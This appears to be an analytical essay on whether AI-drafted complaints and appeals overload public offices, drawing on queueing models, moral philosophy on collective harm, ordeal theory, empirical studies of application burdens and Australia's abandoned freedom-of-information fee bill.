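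First-time plaintiffs, meaning those whose names had not appeared in the sample before, filed 79.4% of the flagged complaints and 70.2% of the others, which counts against the idea that a few serial litigants are behind the surge. But these newcomers may not be the poorest people. The share of self-represented plaintiffs with a fee waiver fell from 42.3% to 35.9% after ChatGPT's release, and flagged complaints were not significantly more likely than others to have a waiver.

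Cohen-Sasson points out that if more people sue and the success rate holds steady, more people win. Having a court consider a grievance may also be of some value, even if it dismisses the case. But dismissed cases take up judges' time too, while other people wait.

Claimants won 26.3% of the cases that Saxony's social courts decided in 2022, 23.4% in 2024 and 21.2% in 2025, according to the Sächsisches Landessozialgericht. The drop between 2022 and 2024 came before the courts saw their first rise in new cases for some time, so AI is unlikely to explain all of it. These rates also leave out cases that ended without a decision, so they don't count the win when a benefits office gives in after receiving a well-written letter. In 2025, the authority conceded in 1,403 cases, the parties settled another 576, and claimants withdrew 5,643.

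The Housing Ombudsman's uphold rate was 62% in 2025-26, during its largest surge. This figure needs some caution because the Ombudsman first filters out complaints it can't investigate, and many of the decisions concern complaints from a year or more earlier. Still, when most complaints succeed, it is hard to describe the queue as mainly nuisance complaints.

### Good claims that nobody makes

A success rate covers only people who file, and many others may not. In the United States, private insurers in the Medicare Advantage programme, which covers older and disabled people, refused about 3.2 million requests for advance approval of treatment in 2023, according to a 2025 analysis by KFF, a health policy research organisation. Patients and doctors appealed about 12% of these refusals, and the insurers wholly or partly reversed about 82% of the appealed refusals.

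People presumably appeal when they have a good case, so the refusals that nobody appealed were probably sounder on average. But even if appeals against them had succeeded only half as often as the actual appeals, insurers would have reversed over a million further refusals. If an assistant encouraged all these patients to appeal, the new appeals would succeed less often than today's, but most of the people it helped to win would otherwise have gone without the treatment or paid for it themselves.

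It would also multiply the number of appeals by about eight. The insurers could hardly blame the patients, since they could avoid much of the work by wrongly refusing fewer claims. The same applies to a landlord or benefits office whose own mistakes produce the complaints against it, but less so to the Housing Ombudsman, which handles other organisations' mistakes.

German claimants also seem to be appealing more often. Schmitz and colleagues note that claimants now respond more often to refusals that have large financial consequences, because responding has become easy, but there is no evidence that their chances of success have improved.

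### Data that could settle the question

Offices could answer much of this from their own files. They would need to group requests by filing month and follow each group until nearly all its cases had ended. For each request, they would record whether the claimant had used the service before, how long the submission was, how many minutes staff spent on it and how it ended, including settlements and concessions. They should count rejections for a missed deadline or a missing document separately from rejections on the merits, because an assistant could prevent many of these procedural rejections.

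Detectors are a poor way to find out who used AI, since they miss reworded text and any advice that a user never copied into the letter. An anonymous survey of a random sample of claimants would work better, provided that the answers had no effect on their cases. The survey could also include a question about whether they would have filed without an assistant. Developers can count how many complaints and appeals their assistants draft, but not how many of these users send.

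An office could measure merit separately from the effects of overload by having someone rewrite a random sample of old and new requests in the same plain style, then giving them to experienced caseworkers with plenty of time to assess them. If newcomers' requests were nearly as strong as everyone else's, refusing them would be very hard to justify, and the office would have good evidence for a larger budget. If almost none had merit and each took hours to handle, limits would look much more reasonable. If the requests were sound but staff spent most of their time searching through padding, shorter drafts would save that time without keeping anyone out.

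## Whether one answer by an assistant can be blamed for a collective burden

Even a well-founded complaint makes other people wait, and the delay it causes depends more on how busy the office already is than on the complaint itself.

### The delay that one request adds

Suppose an office can handle m requests a week and receives a of them, both on average. In the simplest model of a queue, each request spends an average of 1/(m − a) weeks in the office. Multiplying by a gives the time that all of a week's claimants spend waiting, a/(m − a). One more request adds m/(m − a)² to this total. Part of that, 1/(m − a), is the new claimant's own wait. The rest, a/(m − a)², is extra waiting for other people. For an office that can handle 100 requests a week, the results are:

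| Requests a week | Average time in the office | Extra waiting for others, in total, from one more request | People delayed, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.02 weeks | 0.02 weeks | 2 |
| 90 | 0.1 weeks | 0.9 weeks | 90 |
| 95 | 0.2 weeks | 3.8 weeks | 380 |
| 99 | 1 week | 99 weeks | 9,900 |

In every row, each person behind the new request waits an average of a hundredth of a week longer, or about an hour and 40 minutes. The total delay grows because a nearly full office takes longer to catch up after the extra request, and more people arrive in the meantime.

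Longer texts have a similar effect, because they lower the number of requests staff can handle. If capacity drops from 100 to 95 requests a week while 90 arrive, the average time a request spends in the office doubles from 0.1 to 0.2 weeks. One more request then delays other people's requests by a combined 3.6 weeks instead of 0.9.

In the model, requests arrive independently at a steady average rate, and handling times vary at random around a fixed average. A single caseworker stands in for the staff and takes requests in order, and nobody gives up waiting. The results are long-run averages. In the last row, one extra request delays people for 100 weeks on average, and few managers would leave an office 99% full for that long without changing something. The 99 weeks are therefore more a warning about nearly full offices than a forecast.

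The formula no longer applies once arrivals exceed capacity, because the backlog never settles at an average. The Housing Ombudsman seems to be in this position, since it has been accepting cases faster than it completes them.

### Small delays to many people

Most people would ignore a delay of an hour and 40 minutes in a process that takes months. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, lists ignoring such small effects as one of five mistakes in moral mathematics. In his Commuter's Dilemma, the example closest to a queue, someone who drives to work instead of taking the bus saves a little time but might slow a thousand other travellers by two seconds each. Together they lose more time than the driver gains, and if most people decide that two seconds don't matter and drive, everyone is late every day.

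The tenant with the mouldy bedroom has more at stake than the commuter. If a week's wait costs the average claimant £10 (an invented figure), one more complaint costs other people £9 at an office that receives 90 requests a week and £990 at one that receives 99. Repairs worth several thousand pounds would justify her complaint at either office. A complaint about a £50 charge would be worth its cost to others only at the first office.

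Another mistake Parfit identifies is crediting each person with an equal share of a joint result. He imagines five people who together save a hundred trapped miners, although four would have been enough. The fifth could have left to save ten other people by himself, and they die needlessly if he stays. Yet equal shares credit him with 20 lives for staying, which makes staying seem right. Parfit instead compares what happens if a person acts with what happens if he doesn't. In a queue, equal shares understate the effect of one more request. When 99 requests arrive each week, claimants wait a week on average, so an equal share of the waiting is one week. But one more request adds 99 weeks in total to other people's waits.

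Parfit also imagines a thousand Harmless Torturers, who each press a button that makes a thousand victims' pain imperceptibly worse and who together cause severe pain. He gives two possible explanations of why each acts wrongly: each adds a little to many people's suffering, or each belongs to a group that together causes a lot of it. Shrader-Frechette (1987) agrees that people should not ignore such acts but finds Parfit's main arguments highly questionable.

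Which explanation is right matters when something other than AI caused the backlog. Parfit imagined a day when only one torturer comes and the victims are already in pain from natural causes. He was inclined to think that this torturer also acts wrongly, but he knew many people who disagreed. Similarly, an office might have a backlog because a storm damaged thousands of roofs. An AI-written complaint about a service charge would then delay other people just as much as if AI had caused the whole backlog. But if the wrong lies in belonging to the group that caused the backlog, the assistant has an excuse, because the storm caused it.

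In *What We Together Do*, a rough draft, Parfit (1988) gave up the appeal to groups, writing that "the mistake was mine", and argued that the effects of each person's own act were enough. He also held that blame should depend on what a person had reason to believe. By that standard the tenant is largely blameless, because she can't see the other complaints or know how close the office is to its limit.

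### Thresholds and slack

A delay that would be small if everyone shared it may instead make some people wait much longer. Suppose a panel meets every Friday and decides 100 cases from a long backlog. An extra case near the front moves one person to the following Friday, which moves someone else to the Friday after that. Each week, one person waits a week longer. The total delay is the same as if 100 people each waited a hundredth of a week longer.

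Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, thinks many collective harms work this way. In his example, a butcher orders 25 more chickens each time customers have bought 25. Most purchases change nothing, but a customer who doesn't know the day's sales has a one in 25 chance of causing an order for 25 chickens, so the expected effect of her purchase is one more chicken ordered. Kagan makes an exception for someone who knows the numbers. If she knew that other people would buy 66 chickens that day, she could buy the 67th without affecting the order.

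Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, replies that people often do know something about the numbers. He describes a man who prints 20,000 T-shirts a month, sells between 14,000 and 16,000 of them, and will print 25,000 next time only if sales pass 18,000. Each sale leads to almost no extra shirts, because sales are very unlikely to land exactly on the threshold, whereas Kagan's reasoning suggests that each sale leads to about one. For Budolfson, the important evidence is how far current demand is from the threshold. The blog post *When Is Inefficacy Objectionable?* (2020) answers that this kind of slack may excuse the whole group as well as each member, in which case what is right for one person does not conflict with what is right for everyone.

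Budolfson's objection works well for a lightly loaded office. At 50 requests a week, one more delays other people by only about three and a half hours in total. It is weaker at 99 requests, when the office has almost no slack left. The objection also works for decisions an office makes all at once, such as closing its online form. Managers may base that decision on last year's total, and one complaint is unlikely to change it. It would therefore be wrong to divide the harm of a closed form by the number of complaints and hold the tenant responsible for her share.

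Harm that builds up gradually raises another doubt. Nefsky, in *Climate Change and Individual Obligations*, points out that a car journey might raise the sea by a trillionth of a metre without making anyone worse off. Most claimants lose nothing if a reply arrives at three o'clock instead of twenty past one, but a tenant with an eviction hearing that afternoon might lose a great deal. A few of the 9,900 people may well have such a deadline, and the assistant has no reason to assume otherwise. Kagan's reasoning then applies, because each person has a small chance of a serious loss. So the argument from expected effects still holds for a busy queue, even though no single threshold affects everyone.

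Nefsky's main objection is harder to answer. She compares Ms Lavish, who drives her SUV for fun on most Sundays, with Ms Green, who lives frugally and occasionally drives to the woods to hike. One drive by each could produce the same emissions. If the expected harm is too small to make one of Lavish's drives wrong, it makes none of them wrong. If it is large enough, Green's rare trip is probably wrong too. The same problem arises if two tenants dispute identical £50 charges, one with her first complaint and the other with her twelfth this year. Both complaints delay other people equally, so expected harm can't explain why the twelfth seems worse. Someone who wants to treat them differently needs another reason, such as fairness in sharing a scarce service.

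### "What if everyone did that?"

Immanuel Kant's *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) tells people to act only on principles that they could will as universal laws. One of his examples is a man who borrows money and falsely promises to repay it. If everyone did this, nobody would believe such promises, and the trick would stop working. Forged public comments fail the test for the same reason. If everyone sent comments in their neighbours' names, officials would stop trusting comments, and the forgeries would achieve nothing. Honest complaints fare better because, if everyone with a good case complained, offices might be very slow until they hired more staff, but they would still have reason to take complaints seriously.

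Marcus Singer, an American philosopher, looked instead at consequences, arguing in *Generalization in Ethics* (1961) that if it would be disastrous for everyone to do something, nobody should do it without a special reason. He excluded acts that would also be disastrous if nobody did them. Parfit raises the same difficulty about medicine, since a person can't sensibly want either everyone or nobody to practise it. Complaining to an ombudsman is similar. If every tenant complained about everything, the office would come to a halt, but if no tenant ever complained, landlords could more easily ignore mould.

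Singer's argument therefore can't determine whether the tenant should complain, but it does apply to how the tenant complains. If everyone sent fourteen pages where one would do, everyone would wait longer, and nobody would lose anything if they all sent one page instead.

In his draft, Parfit repeats a well-known objection to tests of this kind, which is that ignoring what other people will in fact do can be disastrous. A tenant who kept quiet because of what would happen if everyone complained might go without her repair while everyone else went on complaining. Kagan sets the test aside for a related reason. He wants a solution in which an act's consequences determine whether it is right, and the tenant's complaint doesn't cause anyone else's.

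### One model and many users

These objections are much weaker when one model answers everyone. A developer that asks "What if the assistant gave this answer to everyone who asked?" is making a forecast, because that is roughly what will happen. Researchers have also tried prompting models to apply a similar test.

Assistants are poorly designed for noticing effects on other people. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others*, reviewed 58 studies of assistants that affect people besides their main user. They note that chat formats usually put all human input into a single "user" role, and that training often combines different people's preferences into one score. They define a "non-user" as someone who doesn't operate the assistant but becomes involved through personal information, a shared environment, or the assistant's outputs and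 actions. The caseworker who reads the tenant's letter fits this definition, but the people behind the tenant in the queue barely do, because the conversation contains no information about them and they never see the letter.

A developer can use the idea of a response policy to ask who is likely to be sending a message. Suppose a thousand people ask for help with an information request about parking fines, and ten of them only want to annoy the council (again, invented figures). The assistant can't tell which ten, so it should give the answer that works best for the whole thousand, which is probably to help. This reasoning doesn't depend on the size of the group, so it would be the same for a million people if ten thousand of them were malicious.

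The developer can also add up the effects of all the resulting requests. The number of senders is crucial here, even if they are all honest. A thousand requests could swamp one small council but would hardly matter if spread across a thousand councils. If a developer confuses the question of combined effect with the question of who is asking, its assistant may treat an honest user as a suspect merely because many others want the same thing.

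A developer that estimates the harm of one answer and multiplies can also miss most of the harm of a policy. In the office that can handle 100 requests a week and receives 90, one more request adds a total of 0.9 weeks to other people's waits. Suppose a new assistant brings in nine more requests every week. The average time in the office rises from 0.1 weeks to a full week, so each week's original 90 claimants wait 81 weeks longer in total. That is nine weeks for each new request, ten times the delay caused by a single extra one.

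### From a response policy to responsibility

The argument that a developer is responsible for the burden needs six claims:

1. The model gives roughly the same answer to everyone who sends the same kind of message, so its developer has in effect chosen a policy.
2. The policy leads to more requests, or longer ones, than the office would otherwise receive.
3. The extra work makes other people wait substantially longer.
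4. The developer could have foreseen this.
5. The users' own decisions to send their requests don't remove the developer's responsibility.
6. Another policy would reduce the waiting without costing claimants more than it saved.

If all six are true, the developer shares responsibility for the delay and has a good reason to change the policy.

The claim about similar answers is mostly true, though answers vary by chance and a company that builds a claims app can give the model its own instructions. A tendency to write long letters is still a policy even if some letters are short. Blaming the one answer the tenant receives makes little sense, because it doesn't change the answers the other 999 tenants get. The people who trained the model could have changed all thousand answers.

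It is harder to show that a developer could foresee the burden on a particular office than on offices in general. Public bodies have reported on AI-written letters, so a developer could foresee that long drafts would burden some offices, but it would have much more trouble predicting that its users would overload the Housing Ombudsman in a given month.

A developer would probably reply that its users decide for themselves. In *R v Kennedy* (2007), the House of Lords ruled that a man who prepared a syringe of heroin for another adult had not caused that adult's death, because the adult's decision to inject himself was free, deliberate and informed. The tenant likewise asks for the letter and decides whether to send it.

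Parfit would say that an act can harm someone even if it is a remote part of the cause and other people's acts also contributed, provided that the harm would not have happened without it. This seems right about harm, but blame is a separate question. The tenants who use the assistant are not at fault, so the developer cannot share in any wrongdoing of theirs. If the developer is at fault, it is for choosing a policy carelessly.

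The developer's reply is also weaker because the tenant doesn't know much about the queue. A navigation company that sent every driver down the same narrow lane couldn't fairly blame the drivers for the traffic jam, since only the company knew where it was sending everyone. Still, a driver can usually take another road with little trouble, while a tenant who has been through her landlord's procedure may have nowhere else to complain.

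How much the user decides also varies. The tenant came to the assistant wanting to complain, so she is mainly responsible for the complaint. But if she didn't ask for three pages and eleven court cases and the model adds them by default, the developer is largely responsible for the extra reading. The developer is also more responsible if a user asks only how to remove mould and the assistant suggests a formal complaint, or if an agent files follow-up requests that the user never sees. Others share responsibility too, since the landlord could have repaired the bedroom and whoever sets the office's budget could have paid for more staff.

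### Requests that arrive anyway

A policy is responsible only for the difference it makes. Suppose an assistant drafts 30 of every 100 requests that an office receives and then refuses to draft any more. If 60% of the refused requests arrive anyway, because people write them by hand or use another tool, the office still gets 18 of the 30. The load falls by 12%, not 30%. More generally, the reduction is the assistant's share of requests multiplied by the proportion that people give up on:

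| Share of requests the assistant drafts | 30% made anyway | 60% made anyway | 90% made anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7% | 4% | 1% |
| 30% | 21% | 12% | 3% |
| 60% | 42% | 24% | 6% |

The same calculation limits what anyone can blame the assistant for. If 60% of its users would have filed anyway, only 12 of the 30 requests exist because of it. The assistant may still have made the other 18 longer or shorter.

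A 12% reduction in requests can matter a great deal to a nearly full office. If an office can handle 100 requests a week and the number it receives falls from 99 to about 87, the average time a request takes drops from a week to less than 0.08 weeks. If it receives 110, the same reduction means its backlog shrinks by about three a week instead of growing by ten. Refusals can therefore help even when most people go elsewhere. But 12 out of every 100 people have given up, and at the Housing Ombudsman's uphold rate of 62%, about seven of them have lost something they were owed.

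Displacement also depends on what competitors do. Suppose four equally popular assistants together draft 60 of every 100 requests an institution receives. If one refuses, 90% of the requests it would have drafted might still arrive, so the load would fall by only 1.5%. If all four refuse, perhaps only 40% of theirs would arrive, and the load would fall by 36%. Each company can therefore say correctly that refusing alone would achieve little, even though refusing together would reduce the load substantially.

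This resembles a case in *Reasons and Persons* in which two people shoot a man at the same moment and either shot alone would have killed him, so neither person made a difference. Parfit held at the time that both acted wrongly because together they killed him. *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics* (2004) discusses the objection that this gives moral weight to merely taking part, which would be hard to reconcile with Parfit's rejection of equal shares. The comparison with shooting is also unfair to the companies in one respect, since each is helping people make lawful complaints.

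A company might refuse anyway, saying that it wanted to do its part. Nefsky (2023), in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, argues that taking part gives people no adequate reason to act if their contribution is useless. She thinks an act can sometimes help bring about a result without making the difference by itself, though Fanciullo disputes this in *What Is the Point of Helping?* But if all the refused users open another app, the refusal doesn't help the office even in Nefsky's sense.

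It might make more sense for the companies to act together. *Climate Change, Collective Harm and Legitimate Coercion* (2011) argues that a set of individuals can be responsible, as a "putative group", for harm that predictably results when their separate acts combine. Kahn (2023) discusses duties to coordinate in response to such harms. Four companies could coordinate much more easily than a thousand tenants who have never met.

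Shorter drafts would often achieve the same reduction as refusals with less harm to claimants. Suppose AI padding has cut an office's capacity from 100 requests a week to 95, and 90 arrive. If the assistants wrote concisely and capacity returned to 100, the average time would fall from 0.2 weeks to 0.1, and nobody would have to give up a complaint. Refusals would have to reduce arrivals from 90 to 85 to get the same result. If 60% of the people refused filed anyway, the assistants would have to turn away 12 or 13 people a week, and five of them would never file. The claim that another policy's benefits would outweigh its harm to claimants is therefore fairly easy to defend for shorter drafts, but much harder for refusals.

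### What an assistant would have to know

To hold back for the sake of other claimants, an assistant would need to know how close the channel is to capacity. A small error in that estimate can greatly change the result. Suppose the assistant estimates that an office with capacity for 100 requests a week receives 95. By the formula, one more request adds 3.8 weeks of waiting for other people. If the office actually receives 91, the added wait is 1.1 weeks, and if it receives 99, the added wait is 99 weeks. The assistant can't tell which figure is right from a published backlog, because an office with thousands of open cases may be catching up or falling behind.

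To judge how much one request adds to the burden, an assistant would need to know whether the institution's capacity is fixed. Some offices hire staff when demand rises, so extra requests may shorten the queue in the long run. If assistants discouraged people from complaining, the officials who set budgets might conclude that fewer people needed help. Not every channel is a queue. In a planning consultation, officers have to read all the comments before they decide, so an extra comment delays the decision or reduces the attention each comment gets, but it doesn't push another resident's comment back.

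Blame also depends on how much difference the assistant's answer makes. To estimate this, the developer would need to know what share of the channel's requests its assistant drafts, roughly how many of those would have been sent without it, and roughly how many users send the drafts they get. Someone would also have to compare the delay to others with what the claimant stands to lose without help.

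A chatbot drafting one letter will rarely have any of this information. Parfit's draft describes a choice made in similar ignorance. Ten miners are trapped in one of two shafts, each equally likely. Closing one floodgate would save all ten if they are in the first shaft and none if they are in the second. Closing another would do the reverse, and closing a third would save nine in either case. Parfit thinks the rescuers should close the third gate, although they know that one of the others would save all ten. A short, accurate letter is a similar compromise for the tenant. It saves the caseworker some time if the office is overloaded, and the tenant loses very little if it isn't. A refusal would harm her much more, and it would help almost nobody if the office had spare capacity.

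## Whether effort was a fair filter, and who should limit demand now

Before chatbots, the effort of writing a letter kept many people from sending requests to public offices, without anyone having to refuse them. Now that writing is easy, offices and assistants have some reason to replace that effort with another limit if it mainly deterred people with weak or trivial requests, but much less reason if it mainly deterred people who were ill, busy or bad at writing.

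### The theory of ordeals

In *Targeting Transfers through Restrictions on Recipients* (1982), Nichols and Zeckhauser use "ordeal" to mean a step that burdens claimants and benefits no one else. They discuss welfare programmes, where officials often can't observe who needs help most. In their example, one person would gain 100 units of wellbeing from a benefit and another would gain 10. If each would lose 11 units by qualifying, only the first will apply. Nichols and Zeckhauser suggest that tedious procedures, and even demeaning tests, may sort claimants in this way.

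The ordeal is a waste, so it is justified only if it prevents a larger loss than it causes. Suppose the tenant with the mouldy bedroom would gain 100 units from the Ombudsman's decision, and a neighbour with a dispute about a small charge would gain 10. Suppose also that handling either case means a loss of 30 units to other people through staff time and delay (an invented figure, like the costs in the last two rows).

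| Effort of applying | Tenant's case | Neighbour's case | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | −20 | 50 |
| 11 units for each | 59 | Doesn't apply | 59 |
| 105 for the tenant, 5 for the neighbour | Doesn't apply | −25 | −25 |
| 1 unit for each, with an assistant's help | 69 | −21 | 48 |

When each of them must give up 11 units to apply, the neighbour stays away. This saves 20 units, but the tenant loses 11, so the total rises by 9. If handling a case took 21 units or less from other people, the ordeal would not raise the total.

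The result reverses if the tenant finds the form much harder than her neighbour does. Perhaps she has depression and reads little English, while he is a retired solicitor. The form now keeps out the person with mould and lets in the person with the small charge, which is far worse than having no form. An assistant that makes applying easy for both of them loses 11 units compared with an ordeal that deters only the neighbour, but gains 73 compared with one that deters only the tenant.

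Nichols and Zeckhauser say that restrictions work only if they burden "impostors", the people a programme isn't for, substantially more than the intended recipients. They discuss a girl with viral encephalitis who preferred to be at home, but Medicaid, the American health programme for people on low incomes, would cover her care only in hospital. President Reagan had the rule waived for her. Nichols and Zeckhauser don't object to the exception, but they think the rule may be efficient on average, because most very sick people would choose the hospital anyway.

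A written complaint probably fails their condition. People who could be earning high wages lose more money by standing in a queue, so queuing may put off the better-off. But *Who Is Screened Out* (Deshpande and Li, 2019) shows that the same theory gives the opposite result when the burden is cognitive and falls more heavily on people with lower ability. Setting out two years of repair appointments in formal English is mostly a cognitive burden.

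Effort also sorts people by what they expect to gain, which isn't the same as merit. Someone with a good claim for £60 may give up on a long form that someone with a hopeless claim for £50,000 would complete. People can also misjudge their chances. If the tenant wrongly believed she had one chance in ten, she would expect to gain only 10 units, and an 11-unit form would stop her.

Using effort as a filter also raises a moral objection. *Ethics of Economic Ordeals*, a symposium, mentions critics who think it is humiliating to make people do tasks outside their expertise to get benefits they are already entitled to. These critics have compulsory work in mind, but a milder version of their complaint could be made against a rule that in practice made tenants write like lawyers.

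### Closed offices and offers of help

Deshpande and Li studied the effects of closing 118 US Social Security Administration field offices, which help people apply for disability benefits but don't make the medical decisions. They compared areas that lost their nearest office with areas that lost theirs several years later, before and after each closure. Because the timing was effectively random, the later group shows roughly what would have happened without a closure.

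The closures reduced applications by 10% and the number of people who received benefits by 16%, and the effect lasted at least two years. A typical postcode area had 3.3 fewer applications and 2.6 fewer successful ones each quarter. Nearly four in five of the lost applications would therefore have succeeded, unless some people who still applied were rejected because they lacked help. The closures had the largest effect on people with moderately severe conditions, little education and low earnings.

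Deshpande and Li attribute 54% of the fall in applications to congestion at neighbouring offices, only 4% to longer drives, and the rest to other difficulties of switching offices. The average wait for walk-ins rose by less than five minutes, and processing took 3.4 days longer. If a modest increase in crowding can deter people with good claims, a surge of AI-written applications might also deter those who still apply by phone or in person.

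Deshpande and Li estimate that the closures cost society 5.4 times as much as they saved. The estimate depends on the government's own standard of who deserves disability benefits. If only people with the most severe conditions count as deserving, the closures did more good than harm.

In *Take-Up and Targeting*, Finkelstein and Notowidigdo (2019) ran an experiment that made it easier to apply for food assistance. They identified about 30,000 people in Pennsylvania, aged 60 or over, who were probably eligible but didn't receive it, and randomly divided them into three equal groups. One group got a letter saying that they probably qualified, with a number to call. Another got almost the same letter, but the number reached an adviser who would fill in the application and help collect the documents. The third got nothing.

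After nine months, 6% of the people who got nothing had enrolled, compared with 11% of those who got only the letter and 18% of those who were also offered an adviser. The people who enrolled because of a letter were less needy than those who enrolled without one. They had higher incomes and fewer illnesses, and were more likely to be white and to speak English as their main language. As ordeal theory predicts, the effort of enrolling had been keeping out people who needed the money less.

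The two studies seem to conflict because they measure different things. Deshpande and Li mainly looked at whether officials approved the claims, while Finkelstein and Notowidigdo compared how poor and how ill people were. The studies agree fairly well on the merit of claims. About 75% of applications succeeded in all three Pennsylvania groups, even though the adviser's help roughly tripled the number of applications. Effort did not mainly keep out people without a valid claim in either study, and an ombudsman has to decide whether claims are valid.

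Neither study involved chatbots or complaints. The Pennsylvania letters went only to people who probably qualified, which helps explain the steady success rate. An assistant that drafts whatever a user asks for doesn't screen people this way. About 70% of those who got a letter never called, and they looked needier than those who did. An assistant is likely to miss similar people, because they have to go to it for help.

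### Burdens that officials keep on purpose

Officials have sometimes used effort to keep people out. In a 2018 book, Herd and Moynihan argue that burdens are political choices, even if the people who make them don't always understand the effects. Their gravest example is American immigration policy in the 1930s, which kept people out without Congress having to vote for a ban. The United States had places for about 26,000 German immigrants a year, but left two-thirds of them unfilled between 1932 and 1938. Jewish refugees had to produce police records, certified birth certificates and proof of financial support, often from the government they were fleeing. In 1930 the State Department had told its consuls in Germany to issue visas for no more than a tenth of the quota.

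Their everyday example is the tax return. They cite an estimate that the US tax authority could calculate the bill in advance for 40% of taxpayers, who would only have to check it. California tried this on a small scale from 2005, and people who used it rated it highly. Intuit, which sells tax software, spent $13 million on federal lobbying against such systems and $1 million opposing a candidate who supported California's system.

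Herd and Moynihan's examples are evidence against treating the effort required before AI assistants as a neutral baseline. A developer that made its assistant less helpful might be restoring a policy whose supporters never defended it in public.

### Rules that relied on effort

Other rules depended on effort without anyone planning it. In *Levels of Friction*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz generally wants less friction and would happily let AI do his paperwork, but he argues that some friction is "load bearing", meaning that a rule or system would stop working without it. A shop can offer generous refunds because returning something is annoying enough that most people who bother have a real reason. The law can give people many grounds to sue because suing is expensive and unpleasant. If AI makes filing easy, people can use rights that were mostly impractical to enforce before, but they can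 also threaten to sue more effectively.

Mowshowitz thinks courts could plausibly break under the strain, and that defendants' own use of AI will only partly compensate. American federal courts were still keeping up in mid-2025. In software hiring, his other main example, he reports that AI-assisted applications have already flooded public job portals so badly that applying through one gets people nowhere, and applicants now have to find routes that still take effort.

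Offices may adjust to overload in ways that can favour people with connections. When an employer stops reading applications sent through its portal, people who know somebody at the company do better. A council that stopped reading its complaints inbox would similarly favour residents who could get a councillor to phone the right manager.

Mowshowitz recommends replacing lost friction deliberately and, where possible, with a price, because a fee goes to someone who can use it, while an hour spent on a pointless form benefits no one. He also advises considering relative friction. If a tenant can file a formal complaint in one minute but must wait on hold for forty to report a repair, she will probably complain, even if a report would have got the repair done. Her landlord could reduce complaints by answering the phone promptly.

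### What an office can use instead

An office can try to reduce demand or to handle more of it. The options differ in how quickly they work, whom they keep out and whether they help with long submissions.

| Measure | Speed | Fairness | Effect on long texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fees | Fast if the office already takes payments | Deter poorer people most, though waivers help | None, unless the fee depends on length |
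| Identity checks with a limit per person | Fast where digital identity exists, otherwise slow | Same allowance for everyone, but harder for people without documents | None |
| Structured forms | Weeks for small changes, years for a full redesign | Help people who write badly, but may not suit unusual cases | Strong, because each answer has to be short |
| AI in processing | Fairly fast for single steps, slow for whole decisions | No new barrier, but errors may be hard to spot or challenge | Cuts reading time, but may miss important facts |
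| Automatic payment | Years | Reaches people who would never apply, if records are right | Removes the text altogether |

A fee is better than wasted time in Mowshowitz's sense, but it weighs more heavily on poorer people, so it can fail Nichols and Zeckhauser's condition just as a difficult form can. A hardship waiver helps, though a tenant on benefits may have to fill in another form to get it.

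Charging only people who lose would come closer to sorting by merit. If the charge were £30, someone with a 62% chance of success would pay £11.40 on average, and someone with a 10% chance would pay £27. Schmitz and colleagues list fines for unsuccessful applications, lower payments and narrower eligibility among the ways a government could make requests less attractive. These measures keep working however capable AI becomes, but they usually need legislation. Penalties for losing would also deter people who underestimate their chances. Finkelstein and Notowidigdo's results suggest that needier people underestimate the benefits of applying more than others do.

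Limits per person depend on reliable identity checks. Over 100 jurisdictions have some digital identity system, but the quality varies greatly, and only four of the 12 countries in Schmitz and colleagues' search make one mandatory. CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to tell people from bots, are no longer reliable. Requiring people to attend an appointment in person would still stop an AI agent, but it would also exclude some disabled people.

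A limit could even make letters longer, since a tenant who may complain only once a year has a reason to put everything she can think of into that complaint. Structured forms control length much better, since they can have a field for the date of each repair report and leave little room for case law. They also produce data that a computer can check. But a full redesign is slow, because agencies have to coordinate and often need new laws. Many Western governments have taken decades to build digital systems whose benefits were well known.

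AI can sort incoming letters and draft routine replies, and some countries already let it handle simple cases by itself. But many laws prevent fully automated decisions, and TNO warns that an agency may become dependent on one supplier and struggle to explain its decisions. The tenant could be harmed if an AI summary leaves out the dates she reported the mould.

Automatic payment removes the need to apply, so officials can't be overloaded with applications. It suits benefits that they can calculate from records they already hold. But it may send money to people who need it less. Deshpande and Li cite an Indonesian experiment in which asking households to apply in person, instead of enrolling them automatically, mainly screened out those with higher incomes. Automatic payment also can't settle a dispute about whether a landlord ignored mould, because no official record contains the answer.

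### What governments have done so far

Governments responded explicitly in 56% of the 84 suspected cases of flooding, usually with narrow or non-binding steps such as guidance on using AI. They added friction in 17% of cases, redesigned something in 15% and introduced AI tools of their own in 25%. The redesigns were all small, such as one for South Korea's electronic court system that lets people check whether a case number is real. The AI tools mostly handled a single step, such as spotting fake medical certificates in Brazil.

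Schmitz and colleagues did not measure how well these responses worked, although they write that some appear effective. One of their examples, the reintroduction of fees for freedom-of-information requests in Australia, never happened.

The Australian government introduced a bill in September 2025 that would have allowed application fees, which Parliament had abolished in 2010. The bill left the amounts to regulations, but most Australian states and territories charge between A$30 and A$58. According to a Parliament of Australia digest of the bill (2025), requests for personal information, 72% of the total, would have been exempt, and the regulations had to provide for waivers in cases of financial hardship. The bill would also have banned anonymous requests, let agencies refuse requests that would take more than 40 hours, and given them a new power to refuse vexatious ones.

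The fees could not have paid for the system. Agencies received 34,706 requests in 2023-24 and spent A$86.2 million on them, about A$2,500 each. If everyone outside the exemption had paid A$58, the fees would have raised less than 1% of the A$86.2 million, so they could have saved substantial money only by deterring requests.

The government's evidence about AI was also weak. A minister said AI bots were suspected of generating many of the anonymous requests. The Attorney-General later clarified that eSafety, the online safety regulator, had received nearly 600 requests from an "automated generator". The generator was a web form that the Free Speech Union, a campaign group, had built to help people ask what information eSafety held about them. Officials told a Senate committee that some agencies were receiving long and confusing requests written with AI, but that no law required agencies to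 record them.

eSafety did face a surge of requests, and it said many were part of a campaign to divert its resources. But people using the form were asking for documents about themselves, so the proposed fee would probably not have applied to them. The power to refuse vexatious requests would have suited the problem better. The Centre for Public Integrity, which opposed the fees, described that power as constructive, partly because a requester could ask the Information Commissioner to review a refusal.

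The bill passed the lower house in November, but the opposition, the Greens and many independents objected to it. The government dropped it on 5 March 2026, as InDaily Queensland's *Labor scraps controversial freedom of information bill* (2026) reported, and the Parliament of Australia's record now lists it as "Not Proceeding". By dropping the bill, the government gave up the better-aimed power as well as the fees. In LSJ's *Government backs down on FOI law reforms*, Clancy Moore of Transparency International Australia welcomed the decision but said the existing system was still "plagued by delay, under-resourcing and overuse of secrecy claims".

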